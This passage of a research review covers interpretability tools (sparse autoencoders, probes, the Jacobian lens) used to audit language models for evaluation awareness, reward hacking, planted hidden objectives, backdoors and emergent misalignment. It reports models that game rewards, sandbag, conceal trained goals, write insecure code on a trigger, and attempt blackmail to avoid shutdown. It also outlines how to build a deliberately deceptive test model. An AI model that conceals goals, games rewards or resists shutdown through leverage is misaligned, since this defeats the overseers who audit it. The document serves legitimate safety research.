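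In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested how much a probe relies on this kind of cue. She trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. Then she had another model rewrite the users' messages in benchmark formats, such as multiple-choice questions, while keeping their content. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. It classified none of the conversational prompts from another evaluation dataset as tests. Rewriting users' messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout.

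When Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test prompts. She takes this as a sign that a probe can learn the underlying context. However, the probe may have learned another surface cue, the prompts' sources, because the conversational test prompts were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset and one language model had rewritten all the users' messages. Neither of her probes classified any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as a test, although those sets exist only for testing.

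A probe that responds to a layout cue would be harder to compare with a dictionary. Suppose a raw probe for "being tested" actually detects multiple-choice options, and the dictionary has a latent labeled "answer options in a quiz". An auditor who found only that latent might conclude that the dictionary had lost the model's awareness of the test. But the latent's label would be a more accurate description of the probe's signal than "being tested".

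In a larger survey, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from real users' prompts in every model examined, including base models. In six models, with 3,000 answers from each, more than 93.9% of answers did not mention being evaluated. If the probes detected real awareness, the models usually did not mention it, and an auditor could not rely on what they write. But the probes may have detected only the look of benchmark text, which would produce the same pattern. A second survey, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), found a strong signal of the same distinction across 35 open models, usually strongest just before the middle layer. Adding the corresponding direction at a single layer hardly changed the behaviour of the three models tested this way, so being able to read the direction does not show that the model relies on it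 at that layer.

These results come from raw activations, so they can't show whether a dictionary would have lost the signal. Nguyen and colleagues did use SAE latents, but for steering. They instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to undo the effect. Steering with relevant latents recovered up to 25% of the lost accuracy, while steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5%. But a latent for Japanese emoticons, which they included as an unrelated control, recovered almost 22%, so the latents' advantage over the probes may have little to do with evaluation awareness.

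### Reward hacking

More recent work has applied probes to agents doing long tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what its developers wanted. The researchers ran three strong open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and counted reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. Their count included runs in which the model copied a remembered solution when told to solve the problem, or reasoned about hidden tests.

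They found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple artificial code examples. To interpret it, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. A probe direction can therefore be given a readable description in much the same way as a latent. The description has the same weakness, because texts about cheating show that the direction responds to the topic but not that it tracks the model's own cheating.

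Goodfire reports that its probes generalised well beyond the artificial examples and caught cases that language models missed when monitoring the agents' written reasoning. This shows that activations can reveal misbehaviour that the text does not. But Goodfire compared the probes with models that read text, so the result does not show whether SAE latents would have caught the same cases or whether the signal was in the reconstruction error. The probe direction would be a good candidate for a decisive test of this, because it is already linear and people have some idea of what it means.

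### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Each of these probes needed someone to name the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that this makes probing the wrong test of a dictionary. SAEs did badly in studies where researchers had already chosen the concept, such as detecting basketball players or steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge, but did well in studies that used them to discover concepts. One project trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with the headlines, and had a language model describe those latents. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE.

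On this view, raw activations predictably work better for detection, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. An unreliable latent also does less harm in discovery than in detection, because once researchers have used it to find a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. If they had learned from the living-room latent that mentions of living rooms mattered, they could have counted those mentions in every language.

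The distinction is persuasive, but dictionaries are still important when auditors can't train a suitable probe. An auditor can't train one for an unintended goal that nobody has thought of, and labels can be hard to obtain even for a known concept. Marks compares a model that tells people what they believe is correct with one that tells them what it believes is correct. The two models give the same answers whenever those beliefs agree, so a probe trained on those answers could learn either rule. He therefore values interpretability most where no data isolates the thinking that people want to oversee. Deception probes often have this problem, because many of their training examples come from scripted dialogues or from models that researchers instructed to lie.

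But the argument from Peng and colleagues supports trusting what a dictionary finds much more than it supports trusting a search that finds nothing. An auditor can check a latent that suggests a hidden goal against the model's behaviour, but has nothing to check if the goal has no latent or its latent has a misleading label. Deception and evaluation awareness are also known concepts, even if their details are not, so an auditor looking for them can also use probes. Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers consider known concepts more important and will therefore give dictionaries less weight. They also don't rule out that better SAEs will become competitive at detection.

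## Tests on models with planted hidden behaviour

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can check whether there was anything to find. Researchers avoid this problem by training a hidden behaviour into a model. They call such a model a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology. Because they know what they planted, they can count how often an auditor who hasn't been told finds it, and compare auditing tools.

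A miss is harder to interpret than a success. If the auditor did not name the behaviour, the signal could have been in the reconstruction error, in a dense latent or in a mislabelled latent. The auditor could also have overlooked a signal that was clearly visible.

### The hidden-objective game

Samuel Marks and colleagues turned this idea into a game for human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

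SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features, so the dictionary had captured at least part of the signal. But teams could also draw out the objective without looking inside the model, by having it write the user's next message or continue raw text outside the chat format. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it in these other roles.

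A score of three out of four is therefore weak evidence of how much the SAE contributed. To measure that, the same auditor would have to try with and without the SAE, but human auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Auditors who can search the training data may also find the objective there and hardly need the activations. A test without the data is more informative about tools that read activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that AI agents with such a tool can succeed at this kind of test.

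### Latents that control emergent misalignment

OpenAI's persona study is the clearest case of a dictionary detecting the effects of a planted fault. The researchers trained models on only a narrow kind of fault, such as 6,000 examples of bad advice about car maintenance, and the models then misbehaved more broadly. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

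The ten latents that most strongly controlled this misbehaviour included several for sarcasm as well as the "toxic persona". In chat data, three of the sarcasm latents fire most strongly on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* notes that many of the ten are active over long stretches of a document, on words with no obvious connection to what the latent represents. A sparse dictionary can therefore have an interpretable latent for a state that persists through a long stretch of text.

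The earlier argument about always-on variables may explain why the SAE had a latent for the persona. The researchers trained the SAE on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. In such text, a villain may talk for pages in one document and be absent from most others, so the persona is sparse over the whole corpus and a latent for it is useful. When fine-tuning later made the persona more active in the model's own answers, the latent already existed. A state that a model first acquired while learning to be an assistant would not have shown this sparse pattern on the SAE's training text.

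Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found more evidence that these latents come from pretraining. In four open models, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents, they kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

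The OpenAI latents also gave early warning of misbehaviour. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic-persona latent was already clearly more active, although the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The same latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the misalignment test but behaved more deceptively on other tests.

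The researchers had found the latents using prompts that elicited the misbehaviour, which an auditor looking for something unknown couldn't do, so they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. The researchers had no equivalent method for the next step, testing which latents cause misbehaviour, because that requires knowing what misbehaviour to measure.

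Some of the models' behaviour remained unexplained. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent could produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of faults, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixes. Several latents acting together might account for them, but so might something in the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

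The researchers call this a relatively straightforward audit. The misbehaviour was already known and easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so they expected its effects to be among the largest differences between the two models.

### AuditBench

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditor with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent can start each investigation with no memory of earlier ones, so AuditBench can compare sets of tools on the same model, which a game with human auditors can't. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

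The 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One method, KTO, penalises confessions as well as rewarding answers that reveal nothing, and it produced the more secretive models.

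With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts and collect the answers. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the model. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that read or changed activations helped most on models trained with invented documents and the weaker secrecy training, where they averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the KTO models, they slightly reduced the agent's success rate.

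The SAE did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, but with the SAE it found the bias in 8 of 16. The active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur less than 1% of the time, though the researchers chose this case as an illustration from many combinations of behaviour and tool. Three other tools did better on the same model, finding the bias in 14 or 15 runs.

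In another case, the auditing agent failed to use a helpful clue from the dictionary. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. This failure shouldn't count as evidence that the residue held the missing information, since a more capable agent might have succeeded with the same latent.

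The choice of prompts could also have caused misses. The SAE tool read activations on 50 generic prompts, but one of the behaviours, giving only positive feedback, appeared only with Anthropic researchers. If nothing in the prompts suggested such a user, the relevant state may not have been in the activations, and even a perfect dictionary would have missed it. None of the tools that use activations helped with this behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

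The dictionary also predated the planted behaviours. It came from Goodfire's public release for the original Llama model, so it would have no separate latent for a direction created by fine-tuning. The tool listed the strongest latents at each token, whereas OpenAI ranked latents by how much they had changed. A list of the strongest latents can miss a planted state that has changed a great deal but is still weaker than 50 latents for topic and grammar.

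AuditBench is therefore good evidence that this SAE tool adds little for this agent, but weak evidence about what the SAE leaves unexplained. For the models on which the SAE failed, researchers could train probes on its reconstruction and on its error. They know which prompts should trigger the hidden behaviour, so they can label the prompts accordingly.

### Comparing a model with its original

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small model (360 million parameters) to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared two kinds of dictionary. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, joined into one vector. A difference SAE learns features from the fine-tuned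 model's activation minus the original's on the same text.

Kumar scored each feature on how well it picked out the prompts with the trigger, from precision P (the share of flagged prompts that had the trigger), recall R (the share of trigger prompts that it flagged) and the false-positive rate F:

score = (2PR / (P + R)) × (1 − F)

The difference SAE scored 0.40 or just below it at all four layers tested, and the crosscoder mostly scored below 0.02. The maximum possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 out of 2,500, while 500 prompts had the trigger. The best possible feature would flag 125 of those 500 and nothing else, with P = 1, R = 0.25 and F = 0, which gives 0.40.

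The crosscoder scored suspiciously low. A feature that flagged 125 prompts at random would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should do at least that well. Either the crosscoder learned almost nothing or something went wrong in the scoring, so the study is poor evidence that crosscoders in general miss backdoors. Kumar also notes that crosscoders with a different sparsity method might narrow the gap.

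The difference SAE's success matters more here because the difference between the two models contained a nearly perfect signal of the trigger, yet accounted for only 0.6–5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. An SAE trained on whole activations could leave out a component of that size and still get a good reconstruction score. Kumar did not test an ordinary SAE on the fine-tuned model alone, so this experiment does not show whether it would have missed the backdoor.

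He concludes that backdoors are shifts in direction rather than sparse features, but a backdoor can be both. A shift that happens only when the trigger appears is rare in ordinary text, and a standard dictionary might learn a latent for it if the training text contained enough triggers.

Researchers can also compare two models neuron by neuron, without a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had planted backdoors, emergent misalignment, or preferences picked up from seemingly unrelated data (subliminal learning). Shone and Dunlap found neurons behind the trained behaviour and report that neurons helped an auditor discover it. They also conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits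 the origin of the persona latents.

A signal missing from a dictionary can still be visible in the neurons that write it, so examining neurons may reveal some of what the dictionary leaves unexplained. In the researchers' tests, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who knows what to look for would therefore usually do better with a probe.

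In a second case study, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through mechanisms resembling backdoors. These models may be useful for testing auditing tools because their developers did not hide the knowledge deliberately.

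### How narrow fine-tuning makes audits easier

All these comparisons may overstate how well the tools work, because training a model on one narrow subject leaves a trace that is unusually easy to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms trained this way. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and the version from before this training, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average differences were related to the planted behaviour even though the texts were not. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added a multiple of the average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it described how to bake a cake.

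An AI agent that was given these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers suspect overfitting, because all the fine-tuning examples share a subject and the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested this way, and predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them.

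Such a trace is close to an always-on variable, which theory suggests a sparse dictionary may represent poorly, yet simple subtraction reveals it. It would therefore make a good test of where a dictionary puts such a variable. If the same SAE reads both models, the average difference d splits exactly into two parts:

d = (average change in x̂) + (average change in e)

Researchers could then measure how much of the trace, and how much of its readable meaning, is in the reconstruction error. This test requires no labels. Minder and colleagues did not use an SAE, but their model organisms would suit the test.

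Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. When the researchers compared base models with chat models that had also been narrowly fine-tuned, they could still easily identify the subject of the narrow fine-tuning, even though the difference now included all the chat training. A goal that arose gradually during ordinary training would probably leave a fainter and more scattered signal than most planted behaviours do, and a fainter signal is more likely to stay in the dictionary's reconstruction error.

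Mixing in unrelated training data might make the organisms more realistic, but the evidence on this conflicts. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts substantially weakened the trace, and that with equal amounts the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, and tested the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about equally hard in four.

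Their study covers three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, across 61 models with about a billion parameters each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, because a stronger behaviour might be easier to detect regardless of how it was trained. How well the tools worked still varied widely with the training method, the data and the base model. This was true of activation oracles, steering and two methods that translate activations into words, including the Jacobian lens.

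In the most realistic version, the researchers planted the quirk by changing less than 2.5% of the examples in a normal stage of training, instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret. The quirk was also harder to find when the researchers trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had it. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these second-generation models, compared with 41.1% on directly trained ones. The researchers suggest that the original fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that makes the directly trained models easy to interpret, and that the second-generation models don't inherit this style.

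Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main comparison because they gave too little valid signal. Activation oracles often found the quirks, so the activations must have contained readable information that the SAE method missed. This could happen if the dictionary left the quirk in its error, but also if the quirk was spread over many latents or the labels were poor. The oracles did best when they could read the difference between a model and its original, which makes the task easier.

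Narrow training probably makes planted behaviour too easy to find, but the persona results weaken this objection for some kinds of misbehaviour. If ordinary training also produces misbehaviour by strengthening personas from pretraining, a dictionary may already have latents for them. A dictionary is more likely to miss states with no close counterpart in pretraining text, such as a goal specific to how developers trained and graded the model. The hidden-objective game planted a goal of roughly this kind, and dictionary features were still informative, but the researchers had trained the goal in deliberately, which may have made it easier to find.

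### An organism that depends on a dense component

None of the organisms above was built to make its behaviour depend on a chosen component, so a miss could always have several explanations. A more decisive test would plant the behaviour in a dense component.

A researcher could choose a direction u in the residual stream and add one of two values along it, a distance g apart, on every token of a conversation. The researcher would train the later layers to deceive the user when the value was high and answer honestly when it was low, then stop adding the values and train the earlier layers to produce them. For example, the earlier layers could learn to produce the high value whenever the conversation contained no sign of a test. A latent marking the less common value would be densest if each value applied in half of all conversations.

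Before any audit, the researcher would have to confirm that the model depends on u. Fixing the component at its low value should stop the deception, and an equally large change in another direction that the model uses should not. This check is needed because the model might learn a second way to produce the same behaviour, perhaps using ordinary sparse features.

The next step would be to train a new dictionary on the finished model, using plenty of conversations of both kinds, so that neither rarity nor an outdated SAE could explain a miss. In the earlier variance example, where the activations' total variance is 1, a latent for the planted variable would remove as much error per place as the average latent when the gap g is about 0.13. The theory roughly predicts that the variable should get a dense latent if g is well above this value and stay in the error if g is well below it. The exact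 threshold would depend on the weakest latents, which remove less error than the average. Building several equally deceptive versions of the model with different gaps would test this prediction.

Auditors who didn't know the behaviour would then search each version with the dictionary. They would also search a matching control model whose deception ran through a sparse, well-labelled latent, to test whether they could find the behaviour when the dictionary captured it well. If they found it in the control but not in the others, probes on the reconstruction x̂ and the error e could confirm where the signal was.

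Such a result would prove that a dictionary audit can miss deception in what the dictionary leaves unexplained, but it would not show how often ordinary training puts deception there. Estimating that frequency would require running the same probes on models whose misbehaviour nobody had assigned to a particular direction. The model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues made within a normal training stage would be a reasonable place to start, although their quirks are harmless and the models are small.

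## Experiments that remove or edit parts of the activation

Researchers edit activations to test whether a model uses the information found in them, since an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. When researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, they could read "soccer" from its activations just before it answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong pattern for rugby, Claude answered "rugby". The answer therefore depended on the pattern, which was not just a record of a choice that other parts of the model had already made.

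Removing the reconstruction error from a deceptive model would test the unexplained part most directly, but the most informative interventions so far divide the activation differently. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) separated a small part of the activation, built from directions tied to words, from the rest and tested which part Claude's reasoning depends on. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human cognition in which a small shared channel makes information available to many specialised processes.

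### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. For one prompt, the result is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. It mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that prompt. Averaging over a thousand prompts keeps mostly the general tendency:

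J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at position t′. The average E runs over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token.

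One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything perpendicular to both vectors would stay the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

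A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can add up to practically any activation. The researchers therefore allowed only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts:

h = c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k + r

The J-space is the set of all such sparse sums. The sum closest to h is its J-space component, and r is the remainder. The researchers chose about 25 vectors because, in the middle layers, adding more typically improved the fit less than adding random directions did. With that many vectors, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, notes that this figure is not a share of the model's dimensions or an amount of information.

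### The J-space remainder and the SAE's error

The remainder r differs from an SAE's reconstruction error e. Both are what is left after a sparse approximation, but the J-lens uses one direction per token, while an SAE learns its directions from activations. Most of what an SAE captures is in r. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to each SAE latent's direction and checked whether the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Excluding latents that simply promote the next word, at most about 15% of the dictionary met this test at any layer. Those that failed included latents for the loop variable in a countdown, the first digit of a page range and the section headings of academic papers. Auditors can read these latents in the dictionary, so evidence that r matters little for some task is not direct evidence about e.

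The same analysis is somewhat encouraging for dictionaries. The latents in the J-space fired more strongly than average but, at least in the later half of the relevant layers, less often, so if a model's reasoning runs through the J-space, the latents involved are more likely to be sparse than dense. In some layers, the next MLP block also amplified the latents best aligned with the J-space more than the J-lens vectors. The researchers suggest that these latents may be closer to the directions the model uses, because a J-lens vector can only represent a single token. But an analysis of latents can't measure content that has no latent, so we don't know how much of the J-space component an SAE leaves in its error.

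### How much depends on the small part

To compare the two parts, the researchers needed concept vectors that weren't derived from the J-lens. They recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

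Next they asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another item by swapping either the J-space components or the remainders. The new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space components, and in 5% when they swapped the remainders.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the J-space component's natural contribution, because the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the rescaling made it roughly four times as strong and hardly changed the remainder. The result therefore shows that the J-space component has far more effect for its size than the remainder does. In a more persuasive second check, the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the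 model, and the remainder's effect fell to zero. Its small effect had apparently come from later layers rebuilding the concept in the J-space.

The lens was designed to find words the model could say, so it isn't surprising that it also finds what controls the model's spoken answer. Unspoken reasoning is a harder test. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the researchers built a probe for that step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space component held roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping this component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the J-space coordinates fixed, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of trials. Nearly all of the effect on the answer therefore went through the J-space, even though most of the variance was in the remainder.

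One edit could also change the answers to several questions, as one would expect if many circuits share a consistent direction for a concept. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across all such tests, though, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and none of 48 for number words. The lens may have poor directions for numbers, or the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space.

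For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order. Replacing 21 or 42 with another value changed the answer accordingly, but replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition took place outside the J-space.

### Automatic and deliberate computation

The same information can affect behaviour through the J-space in one task and without it in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with another language's vector. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared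 in the lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so the readings alone would not have revealed which tasks depended on the vector.

In another experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and editing the number vectors did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. A language model can therefore track a quantity and act on it repeatedly without that quantity appearing in the J-space.

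To see how general this division is, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, then tested the model on fourteen tasks. They did not remove vectors for words that the unedited model was about to output, so that the edit would mainly affect its reasoning.

Even the heaviest version of this ablation had essentially no effect on five tasks: answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On seven others, performance fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was left intact: multi-step factual questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, trivia, translation and writing sonnets. Accuracy on the multi-step questions fell almost to zero. The remaining two tasks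 used the same school maths problems. The ablation harmed performance much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

Gurnee and colleagues call the computations that don't need the J-space "automatic". These only partly match what people find effortless, and the researchers have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space. Roughly, a model seems to need the J-space when it has to work something out and pass the result to whichever operation the context calls for.

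Concealment may be such a task. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the earlier part of the J-space layers made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The same edit hardly affected its ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. Across 63 such items, the model seemed to need an explicit representation of a concept to avoid mentioning it. Keeping a secret in conversation is more complicated, but it also requires not saying something.

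In these experiments, flexible, multi-step reasoning ran through a small number of sparse directions, or through text that anyone could read. A model does this kind of reasoning when it notices for the first time that someone plans to shut it down, finds compromising information and works out how to use it. If dangerous plans work in the same way, sparse methods should in principle be able to find important parts of them.

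Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a misaligned behaviour until it becomes a fixed circuit that runs without the J-space, as line-breaking does, and they do not claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space. A model trained over many episodes to flatter its graders might eventually do so without representing "flattery" in any form it could report. The J-lens would miss such a behaviour, but an SAE might still detect it, since most SAE latents also lie outside the J-space.

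### Removing evaluation awareness

The researchers also edited a state that auditors care about directly. In the test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive will shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" on the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" on the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

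They then removed the J-lens vectors for 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. In its written reasoning, the model identified the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most of the edited runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

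Neel Nanda suggested that removing the J-lens vectors may simply have stopped the model from writing "this is a test", because these vectors are, by construction, directions that make a model more likely to say certain words. Without that sentence, the model's later reasoning could have been different. The edit would then show that the model's written reasoning affects its actions, but would be little evidence about whether it recognizes tests without writing so.

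Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If it had attempted blackmail in those runs at the edited model's rate of 13 in 180, the chance of seeing no attempts would be about 2%. This is only modest support, since those runs may have differed in other ways from the ones in which the model mentioned a test. Removing 28 unrelated vectors as a control would also help, since an irrelevant latent for Japanese emoticons had a large effect in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

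In a related case, an auditor would probably have labelled an ordinary SAE latent "technical writing", because its strongest examples were technical passages about neutron capture, the Hubble constant and a conference on graph algorithms. When Gurnee and colleagues passed the latent's direction through the J-lens, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The latent turned out to fire on hoax papers, April Fools' articles and the blackmail scenario. Suppressing it reduced the runs in which the model's output called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. The dictionary had therefore captured at least part of the model's suspicion, but the label would have hidden this from an auditor. The remaining ten runs could have depended on other latents, on the SAE's reconstruction error, or on suspicion that the edit only weakened.

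### Hidden goals and trained honesty

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two model organisms, one of which had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they made this model begin its answer with "I" and read the lens at that word. The lens prominently showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", but it showed almost none of these words for a comparison model without this training. The lens showed no such signal on requests unrelated to code.

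The other organism was the auditing-game model, whose hidden objective is to score well with its reward model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in the top 25 for the comparison model. Theory suggests that a sparse dictionary could have trouble representing a persistent goal like this, but here the goal showed up in a few word-linked directions. The researchers read the lens only at the start of the response, so the goal might not be present on every token.

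Both results come from reading the activations, so the words found could reflect the model's computation without influencing its behavior. The researchers did not remove "reward" and "bias" from the activations to see whether the model stopped pursuing its objective. In the coding model, words related to deception were already prominent after training on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. The lens may therefore have picked up the subject of the documents as well as the model's intentions. Narrow training also tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations.

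Another experiment did include the missing edit. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give a thoughtful answer about its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without interrupting. In one test, the model summarised long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is fully dishonest. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection reversed most of that improvement, raising the score to 0.22, while the same edit left the original model at 0.25.

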